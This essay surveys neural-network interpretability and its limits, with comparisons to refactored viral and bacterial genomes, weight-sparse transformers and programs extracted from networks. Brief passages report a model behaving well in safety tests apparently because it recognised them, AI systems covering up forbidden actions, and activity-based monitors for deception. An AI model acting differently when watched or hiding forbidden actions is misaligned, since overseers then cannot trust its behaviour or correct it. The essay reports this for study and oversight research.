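In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people felt. A standard analysis found voxels (small volumes of the scan) in its brain that appeared to respond. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests of noise produce about 50 false positives.

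*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model. The model's weights were random, so it had learned nothing about films or language. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found patterns in its activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activity could also tell positive from negative reviews better than chance.

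Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the classifier succeeds for a different reason. Random weights transform a sentence but preserve information about its words, so "dreadful" and "delightful" still produce different activity, and the classifier can learn which activity goes with which kind of review. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model determines whether a review is positive.

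Other methods have failed similar tests. Sparse autoencoders find apparently readable features in untrained language models, and methods for finding circuits or matching a network to an algorithm can also produce explanations of random networks. Some of what these methods find in a trained model may still be true, but finding readable features isn't enough to show that training put them there.

The paper's main remedy is to run the same analysis on altered versions of the model. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only one block, rotate the activity at random, shuffle the labels, or use a copy saved partway through training. Each control tests a different alternative explanation, and several need no extra training. Twenty random versions can be enough for a basic test, because if the trained model scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

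The paper calls a comparison with random weights a low bar. An explanation that passes has captured something about the trained network, but a rival explanation might pass too. All five circuits in the six-unit network describe something real, so researchers could not use this kind of control to choose between them.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

A common way to find a circuit is to start with the whole network and remove one unit at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the output unchanged. In the six-unit network, one unit would be enough to produce the same output, but this search can remove only F. It then stops, because removing any one of the other five units changes the output.

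Trying every possible circuit would avoid the problem, but 60 neurons have about 10¹⁸ subsets, and a computer testing a billion a second would need more than 36 years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists assume, no fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network. This holds even if the circuit has to reproduce the network's answer to only one input. It also holds if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be nearly as small as possible. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input makes the search harder still.

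*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) similarly reports that, in models of brain circuits, finding the smallest set of neurons whose loss abolishes a behaviour is intractable in the worst case. The paper derives this from the difficulty of simulating such circuits. The difficulty probably comes from circuits that feed back on themselves and run for an enormous number of steps before they settle. An animal that reacts within a second is unlikely to depend on such a circuit.

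A hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every network, but one may still work on the networks that training produces. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once is also intractable in the worst case, yet programs often solve large examples. Adolfi and colleagues showed that researchers can translate the search for a circuit that works on one input into this kind of problem and try those programs on it.

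They doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that fail on new inputs. But they conclude that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models", partly because easier questions can still have useful answers. For example, researchers can quickly find a working circuit and one neuron it can't do without. To do this, researchers list the neurons and search for the point at which removing neurons from the front of the list breaks the behaviour. Halving the search range with each test locates this point among 459,000 neurons in about 19 tests. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but researchers know one whose removal will break it.

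People also seldom need the smallest circuit. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons for grammatical agreement, and it would be just as useful even if 190 of those neurons were enough.

Hadad and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees on real networks. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a continuous region around a set of examples. This method produced circuits with such proofs on several standard vision models, whereas tiny changes to the input could make circuits from ordinary sampling methods disagree with the full network. These vision models are far smaller than a language model, and the proof covers only the chosen region.

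### Explaining the training instead of the network

In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested that people may understand a neural network better by studying how it learns than by studying its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights that store what many kinds of object look like. Lillicrap and Kording argued that the compact things to understand are the architecture, objective and learning rule, along with the training data. They expected the same to be true of brains, and proposed that neuroscientists concentrate on development and learning.

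Their argument is also a reason to doubt a popular analogy with physics, in which a brain might have a short description like that of a gas. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following its atoms because the atoms are interchangeable for most purposes. But the weights of a network store thousands of separate facts, and a short description would have to leave most of them out.

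This approach suits questions about what kind of network a training method will produce. For example, the simulations of changing goals and connection costs explain why modules appear, without describing any particular network in detail.

The strongest objection is that people also need to know what one particular network will do, and the training code alone often can't tell them. Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the same butterfly with the same objective, and some random starting weights produced tidier internal structure than others. Lindsey (2026) gives a practical example from Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Knowing how developers trained the model may suggest causes,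 but investigators still have to find out which one was responsible in that case.

Lillicrap and Kording could reply that running the model again would answer many such questions. But getting answers this way isn't necessarily understanding, and the same applies to Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's pairing of a person with a computer.

### The laboratories change their aims

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear test of success.

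Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers found a direction in its activity that represented being tested and subtracted it. The model then showed misaligned behaviour in about 8 per cent of cases. The researchers could do this without knowing how the rest of the model worked.

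The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity using few features. Nanda and colleagues later concluded that nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or what greater accuracy would allow people to do. They attribute the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding" and think near-complete reverse-engineering is still far off, though they don't rule it out.

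Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account has been hard to produce, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. Anthropic has trained Claude to produce such translations.

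*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, they will stop doing work that produces understanding. It also argues that a model translating a network's activity into text can describe thoughts that were never there, and that people can't trace which part of the activity led to which words.

Commenters on the DeepMind post disagreed about whether a deeper theory is worth pursuing. One argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the practical value of their theories, and that a fundamental science of intelligence is still possible. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and expected those to reduce the risks from AI substantially. The fact that two laboratories changed their aims is evidence that complete explanation is hard with present methods. It is weaker evidence that complete explanation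 is impossible, since both teams were also responding to safety problems that had become more urgent.

### Incomplete explanations in new situations

An incomplete account of a model can still be useful, but some obstacles affect both complete and incomplete accounts. The number of parts matters much less for a narrow question, such as whether a model represents its situation as a test, and answering that question doesn't require the smallest possible circuit. Compensation and ambiguity are more serious for narrow explanations because they can make an explanation wrong as well as incomplete. If another part of the model can also detect the test, removing one direction may not be enough to remove that information.

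Critics therefore ask for explanations that also work in situations researchers haven't examined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* judges an explanation by whether people can use it to predict and change what a system does, including after new interventions and when the data are noisy. Nanda and colleagues applied a test of this kind to sparse autoencoders, whose readable features had looked meaningful on familiar text. They predicted that classifiers built from a few of these features would perform better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but this was largely false.

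The reliability researchers need depends on the use. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, suggests that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. At those rates, researchers would miss about one use of a concept in five. That may be acceptable when they want to know how a model usually handles a topic. It is riskier when they are watching for rare deception, particularly if they tend to miss unusual concepts. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activity, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

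## Designing or training systems to be understood

People can rebuild an evolved system from separate parts to make it easier to understand, or train a neural network under rules that keep it simple. Biologists and AI researchers have tried both, usually losing some performance.

### A virus rewritten in separate parts

Programmers refactor a program when they reorganise its code without changing what it does. Chan, Kosuri and Endy (2005) did this to the genome of T7, a virus that infects *E. coli*, in *Refactoring bacteriophage T7*. The genome has 39,937 base pairs (the letters of DNA) and 57 known or suspected genes. These encode up to 60 proteins, of which only 35 had a known function.

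Endy and others had already simulated T7 infections on a computer, but some of their predictions had failed. One mutant was predicted to grow faster than the natural virus, but it grew more slowly. One possible reason was that the simulation treated the genes as separate, whereas some overlap in the real genome. The signal for making gene 3's protein lies inside gene 2.8, so changing that signal also changes gene 2.8.

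The researchers divided the genome into 73 parts. Where two parts overlapped, they duplicated the shared DNA and then disabled the extra copy of any function that now appeared twice. This didn't alter the proteins, because several three-letter DNA codes can stand for the same protein building block. They also added a cutting site at each end of every part. They built the first 32 parts, replacing 11,515 base pairs with 12,179 new ones, and joined them to the rest of the natural genome.

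The virus survived more than 600 simultaneous changes, and Chan and colleagues could cut out 30 of the 32 parts individually. It took 22 per cent longer than the natural virus to break open a culture of bacteria. The new genome was easier to take apart, but they hadn't yet shown that its behaviour was easier to predict.

In *Evolutionary Stability of a Refactored Phage Genome*, Springman, Molineux and colleagues (2012) let the rewritten virus evolve in two growth media. It recovered most of its lost fitness and kept 45 of the 65 inserted sequences in one medium and 40 in the other. About half of the lost sequences disappeared in large deletions that are also common when the natural virus evolves. Most of the tidying therefore did the virus little harm. But in both media, evolution removed the separation between genes 1.7 and 1.8 and restored the natural sequence. The overlap between genes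 2.8 and 3 also turned out to help control how gene 3's protein is made, which a model that treated the two genes as independent would get wrong.

*A fully decompressed synthetic bacteriophage øX174 genome assembled and archived in yeast* describes a second virus that also remained infectious after researchers separated all its overlapping genes.

### Rebuilding the genes for nitrogen fixation

Temme, Zhao and Voigt (2012), in *Refactoring the nitrogen fixation gene cluster from Klebsiella oxytoca*, changed far more. The bacterium uses a cluster of 20 genes to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The researchers removed the regulatory genes and all the DNA between genes, then rewrote the DNA sequences of the remaining genes to destroy any hidden signals inside them. They controlled the genes with synthetic parts whose strength they had measured. The finished system had 89 parts, each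 with a defined function.

The rebuilt genes worked at 7.4 per cent of the natural activity, and bacteria that depended on them for nitrogen grew 3.5 times more slowly. Temme and colleagues call such a loss an expected result of simplifying a highly evolved system, but they gained control over the genes. They could replace one small ring of DNA to change which chemical switched the genes on. Ammonia, which shuts down the natural genes, only reduced the activity of the rebuilt ones.

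The loss seems to depend on how finely researchers divide the system. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Using Synthetic Biology to Distinguish and Overcome Regulatory and Functional Barriers*, reassembled a very similar cluster from larger blocks. Each block was an operon, a row of neighbouring genes that the cell reads together. The reassembled cluster kept about 100 per cent of the natural activity, but the researchers didn't need to know why evolution had arranged the genes within each block as it had.

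Small parts also make it easier to search for a better design. In *Functional optimization of gene clusters by combinatorial design and assembly*, Smanski and colleagues built hundreds of variants of the finely divided cluster by changing the order, direction and control of its genes. According to a tweet collected by Altmetric, one variant reached 57 per cent of the natural activity. Trial and error could therefore recover much of the lost performance while keeping the parts just as distinct.

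Refactoring can even increase output. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* describes a gene cluster for the antibiotic erythromycin that researchers had moved into *E. coli*. The cluster yielded more after they recoded its genes, possibly because this removed regulatory signals inside them.

### A minimal cell with unknown parts

Another way to simplify an organism is to remove everything it can live without. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) first designed a minimal genome mainly from what biologists already knew, but it failed to produce a living cell. They then used better methods of disrupting genes at random to see which ones the cell needed, and found many that a cell can survive without but needs in order to grow well.

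After four rounds of designing, building and testing, Hutchison's team had a living cell with 473 genes, called JCVI-syn3.0. They didn't know the biological function of 149 of those genes. The cell takes about 180 minutes to double, compared with about 60 for its natural ancestor. A later version with a few more genes takes about 120.

The number of unknown genes has fallen since then, but how far depends on what counts as known. In 2016, 84 of the 149 had a general label, such as the type of reaction the protein carries out, and about 65 had no known function. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, found 56 that still had no informative label. They compared the predicted shapes of these genes' proteins with known ones and suggested functions for about a quarter of them. That leaves roughly 42 genes without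 a predicted function, and experiments still need to confirm many of the predictions.

*The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* reports that even in *E. coli*, a well-studied bacterium, about 34 per cent of genes lack experimental evidence of their function. This figure can include genes that have been labelled with a function but not tested.

The minimal cell shows that people can build a working system without understanding all its parts. Removing parts reduces how many need explaining but doesn't explain the rest. A 2024 review of *Mesoplasma florum*, another very simple bacterium, describes the rules of genome design as poorly understood and says most projects rely on trial and error.

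### Training with most weights at zero

Developers can make a neural network simpler while they train it, instead of rebuilding it afterwards. In November 2025, an OpenAI team tried this with small language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections for people to explain. Their method has four steps:

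1. They train a model on Python code. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number they keep, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.
2. They choose a narrow task in which the model has to pick one of two possible next tokens. They wrote 20 such tasks.
3. They prune the model. A program looks for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task to a fixed standard, and freezes every other node at its average activity. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention layer, or a point where either one reads from the residual stream or writes to it.
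4. They read the nodes and connections that remain.

The simplest example is closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. The model closes with a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

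A second circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. A simple list needs one, and the last item of a list within a list needs two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to that average.

This method should fail in predictable ways. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 80 tokens give only 0.025. The model should therefore close a very long nested list with one bracket instead of two. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two. The model made both mistakes, and the first also occurred in the full model, before any pruning. By Woodward's standard, this is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram, because the circuit let researchers predict errors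 on inputs unlike those used to find it.

Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, but freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged its performance.

However, Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The string-closing circuit's four main components have 41 connections, of which the task uses 9, so someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

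### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because each neuron then has fewer connections and training has more ways to arrange them.

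Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas an ordinary model such as Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described scale and cost as obstacles. Better software may reduce the cost, but Gao and colleagues think networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

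They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each layer's activity between the two models. During training, they ran hybrids that took some layers from one model and the rest from the other, and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the ordinary model's.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave the ordinary model a text that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the value representing the type of mark from double to single, then used a bridge to translate that change and apply it to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make it treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", had a weaker effect. These results suggest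 that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways, but they don't show that the ordinary model uses the same nine connections as the sparse one. The test was also limited to an ordinary model with only four layers.

Several papers have followed up on this work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim from neurons to single weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) treats a weight-sparse model as a controlled testbed for interpretability research, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) aims to extract circuits more efficiently.

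*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from the same year, raises the main worry. A circuit is unfaithful if it gets the right answers by a different method from the full model, like unit A in the earlier network of six units. Freezing nodes at their average could mislead researchers in a similar way, and Gao and colleagues accept that this test isn't conclusive. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the circuit predicted a mistake that the full model made.

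### Other penalties that produce modules

Attempts to make trained networks modular are much older. In 1992, Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan favoured short connections during training, as brains seem to. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark revived the idea in 2023. They gave every neuron a position, penalised strong connections more when they were longer, and swapped neurons' positions when this shortened the wiring. Some of their small networks visibly separated into modules.

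Qian and colleagues' networks became modular when noise grew with activity. This noise disturbs the output most when a neuron is very active and has strong outgoing weights. They therefore removed the noise and penalised that combination directly, multiplying each squared outgoing weight by a measure of the neuron's activity.

The earlier two-channel example shows how this can favour modules. Suppose x is 3 and y is 0. If the penalty is the total size of the activity, the modular design has a penalty of 3, because only one channel is active. The mixed design has an activity of about 2.12 in each channel, so its penalty is about 4.24. If the penalty uses the square of the activity instead, both designs have a penalty of 9. This agrees with the researchers' finding that noise of the corresponding kind did not produce modules in linear networks, but the squared penalty did produce them in networks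 of nonlinear neurons.

With this penalty, a network that computed four unrelated functions divided into four groups of neurons. But the number of examples it needed grew exponentially with the number of functions. By the paper's formula, if one function needed 10 examples, four would need about 40,000 and eight about 800 million. The penalty may therefore be of little use for discovering many modules at once. Networks that were already modular generalised better to unfamiliar inputs, so the penalty might help more if training could reuse modules from an earlier task.

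In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) made groups of neurons compete for images. For each image, only the most active group in a layer passes on its signals, much as a router selects experts. A two-part penalty pushes the network to favour a single group strongly for each image and to use all the groups equally often. Without the second part, one group could win every time and become still better at winning.

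Nobody assigned images to the groups, but related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. The groups had to compete during training to be able to work alone. If all of them stayed active until training was over, they still specialised but depended on one another. Knowing that one group handles dogs also doesn't explain how it distinguishes a beagle from a spaniel.

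Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated each important weight's influence was on one of their five arithmetic tasks. In the deepest hidden layer, this score rose from 0.28 without a penalty on the weights' absolute values to 0.88 with one. They could also reconnect the weights for simple operations to calculate a(a + b) without retraining.

| What training discouraged | Modularity gained | Performance lost | Scale |
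|---|---|---|---|
| nonzero weights | circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same ability | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| high activity combined with strong outgoing weights | four separate groups for four functions | in the version with noise, error rose as the groups became clearer | three layers of 32 neurons |
| using several groups for one image | related classes share a group three times as often as chance | about 1 percentage point of accuracy | layers of 512 neurons, 100 classes of image |
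| large absolute weights | concentration on one task up from 0.28 to 0.88 | given only for parts of a network relative to the whole | three layers of 300 neurons, and a tiny transformer |

The second column contains four different measures, so the table can't show which method works best. None of the networks in the last column is close to the size of a leading language model, which is a problem for all the methods. Only the first method has produced step-by-step explanations of how a network does a task, though modules from the others might make such explanations easier to find.

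### Evolving programs in readable code

Researchers can search directly for programs in a language people already read, instead of trying to make weights readable. Google DeepMind did this with FunSearch in 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both work like a genetic algorithm, except that a language model makes the mutations by reading some of the best programs so far and writing a modified version.

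AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. The rule recovered on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and Google preferred it to a trained neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. Mathematicians also discovered a symmetry in a problem by reading one of FunSearch's programs, and they used the symmetry to narrow the next search and get a better result.

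AlphaEvolve also discovered a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Its instructions for which numbers to add and multiply are readable, and anyone with enough patience can check that they give the right answer. But the method isn't easy to understand, because reading the instructions doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough or whether 47 would be.

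Robby's table is an even clearer example, since its entries are plain instructions but the strategy as a whole is hard to follow. Genomes are also written in an alphabet that people can read. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* describes working virus genomes generated by an AI model and says people could not have designed them by reasoning. Researchers know every letter of these genomes but not why each combination works.

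Programs written by a language model are in some ways easier to understand than Robby's table. The model learned from code that people wrote for one another, so it tends to use meaningful names and divide its work into functions. But AlphaEvolve's search mainly scores programs on what they achieve, and a misleading name or comment does not lower the score. Over many generations, a program can also accumulate special cases that help on the test problems but serve no general purpose. Researchers could add a penalty for length, but a shorter program may be harder to follow.

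A practical test is to have people read an evolved program, change one line, and predict the effect on its score before running it. The data-centre rule is short enough that engineers would probably do well.

### Extracting programs from trained networks

Researchers can also train a network and then translate it into a program. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues did this automatically for small recurrent networks. Their method finds a simple code in the network's activity, such as a few bits or whole numbers, then searches for formulas that describe how those values change at each step and writes the result in Python. For example, a network that adds binary numbers has to store whether to carry a 1, so the method can replace the network's activity with a single bit. It produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks.

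In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained a small transformer under restrictions that made it easier to translate into code. Each part could read and write only variables with a limited set of values, so a computer could convert the trained network directly into Python. People could then look for mistakes with ordinary programming tools.

Translating a neural network into Python makes it easier to understand only if the translation replaces many numbers with a few variables that mean something. Any network can become a Python program by having its weights copied into the code as a list of numbers, but that program is exactly as hard to understand as the network. Such a simplification was possible for binary addition because the task has a short solution and the network had learned it. For the language models that subtract with thousands of rough rules, the program would be very long, and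 its readers would still struggle to predict its mistakes.

### Why nobody has written a language model by hand

A programmer could replace the string-closing circuit with one line of code that finds the opening quotation mark and repeats it. But nobody has written a program by hand that matches a trained language model across everything it does. Some might conclude from this that people don't, or even can't, understand what such models do.

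Part of the explanation is how much a model knows. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is up to 2 billion bytes. A programmer who wrote 100 40-character lines a day would need 2,000 working years to type that much, so even someone who understood every line could not write the program in a lifetime.

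However, a large organisation could do 2,000 years of work, so the amount of work can't be the only obstacle. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Over several decades, it took well over 1,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of facts and rules, but it never came close to trained models' general command of language. The comparison isn't exact, because Cyc was built for logical reasoning rather than for producing text.

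The experience of building Cyc suggests that much of what people know about language is hard for them to write down. Most English speakers can hear that "a big red ball" is right and "a red big ball" is wrong, but few could state the rule. A language program needs a great many such rules, each with a strength that determines how much it counts when rules conflict. Training sets all these strengths together by trial and correction, whereas a person setting them by hand would have to consider how each one interacted with thousands of others.

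Programmers have done better where a task has a compact description. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by combining a very fast search with largely hand-designed rules for evaluating positions. But even in chess, trained networks later evaluated positions more accurately than hand-written rules, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, dropped its hand-written rules in 2023.

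The fact that nobody has written a language model by hand is therefore good evidence that no short list of known rules can do the same job. It is weak evidence that people can't understand trained models, because building a system and understanding it are different abilities. Hutchison's team built a living cell without knowing what a third of its genes did, and astronomers can explain much about how a star works, though nobody can build one.

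Replacing one part of a model at a time would be a fairer test. Researchers could remove the components that a trained model uses to close quotations, put hand-written code in their place, and check whether the model still worked on both ordinary text and the test problems. Performance should hardly change if the code did everything those components did, and any new errors would show where the explanation was incomplete. Repeating this with randomly chosen parts would also give a fairer estimate of how much of the model people can explain than studying a few circuits chosen because they looked simple.
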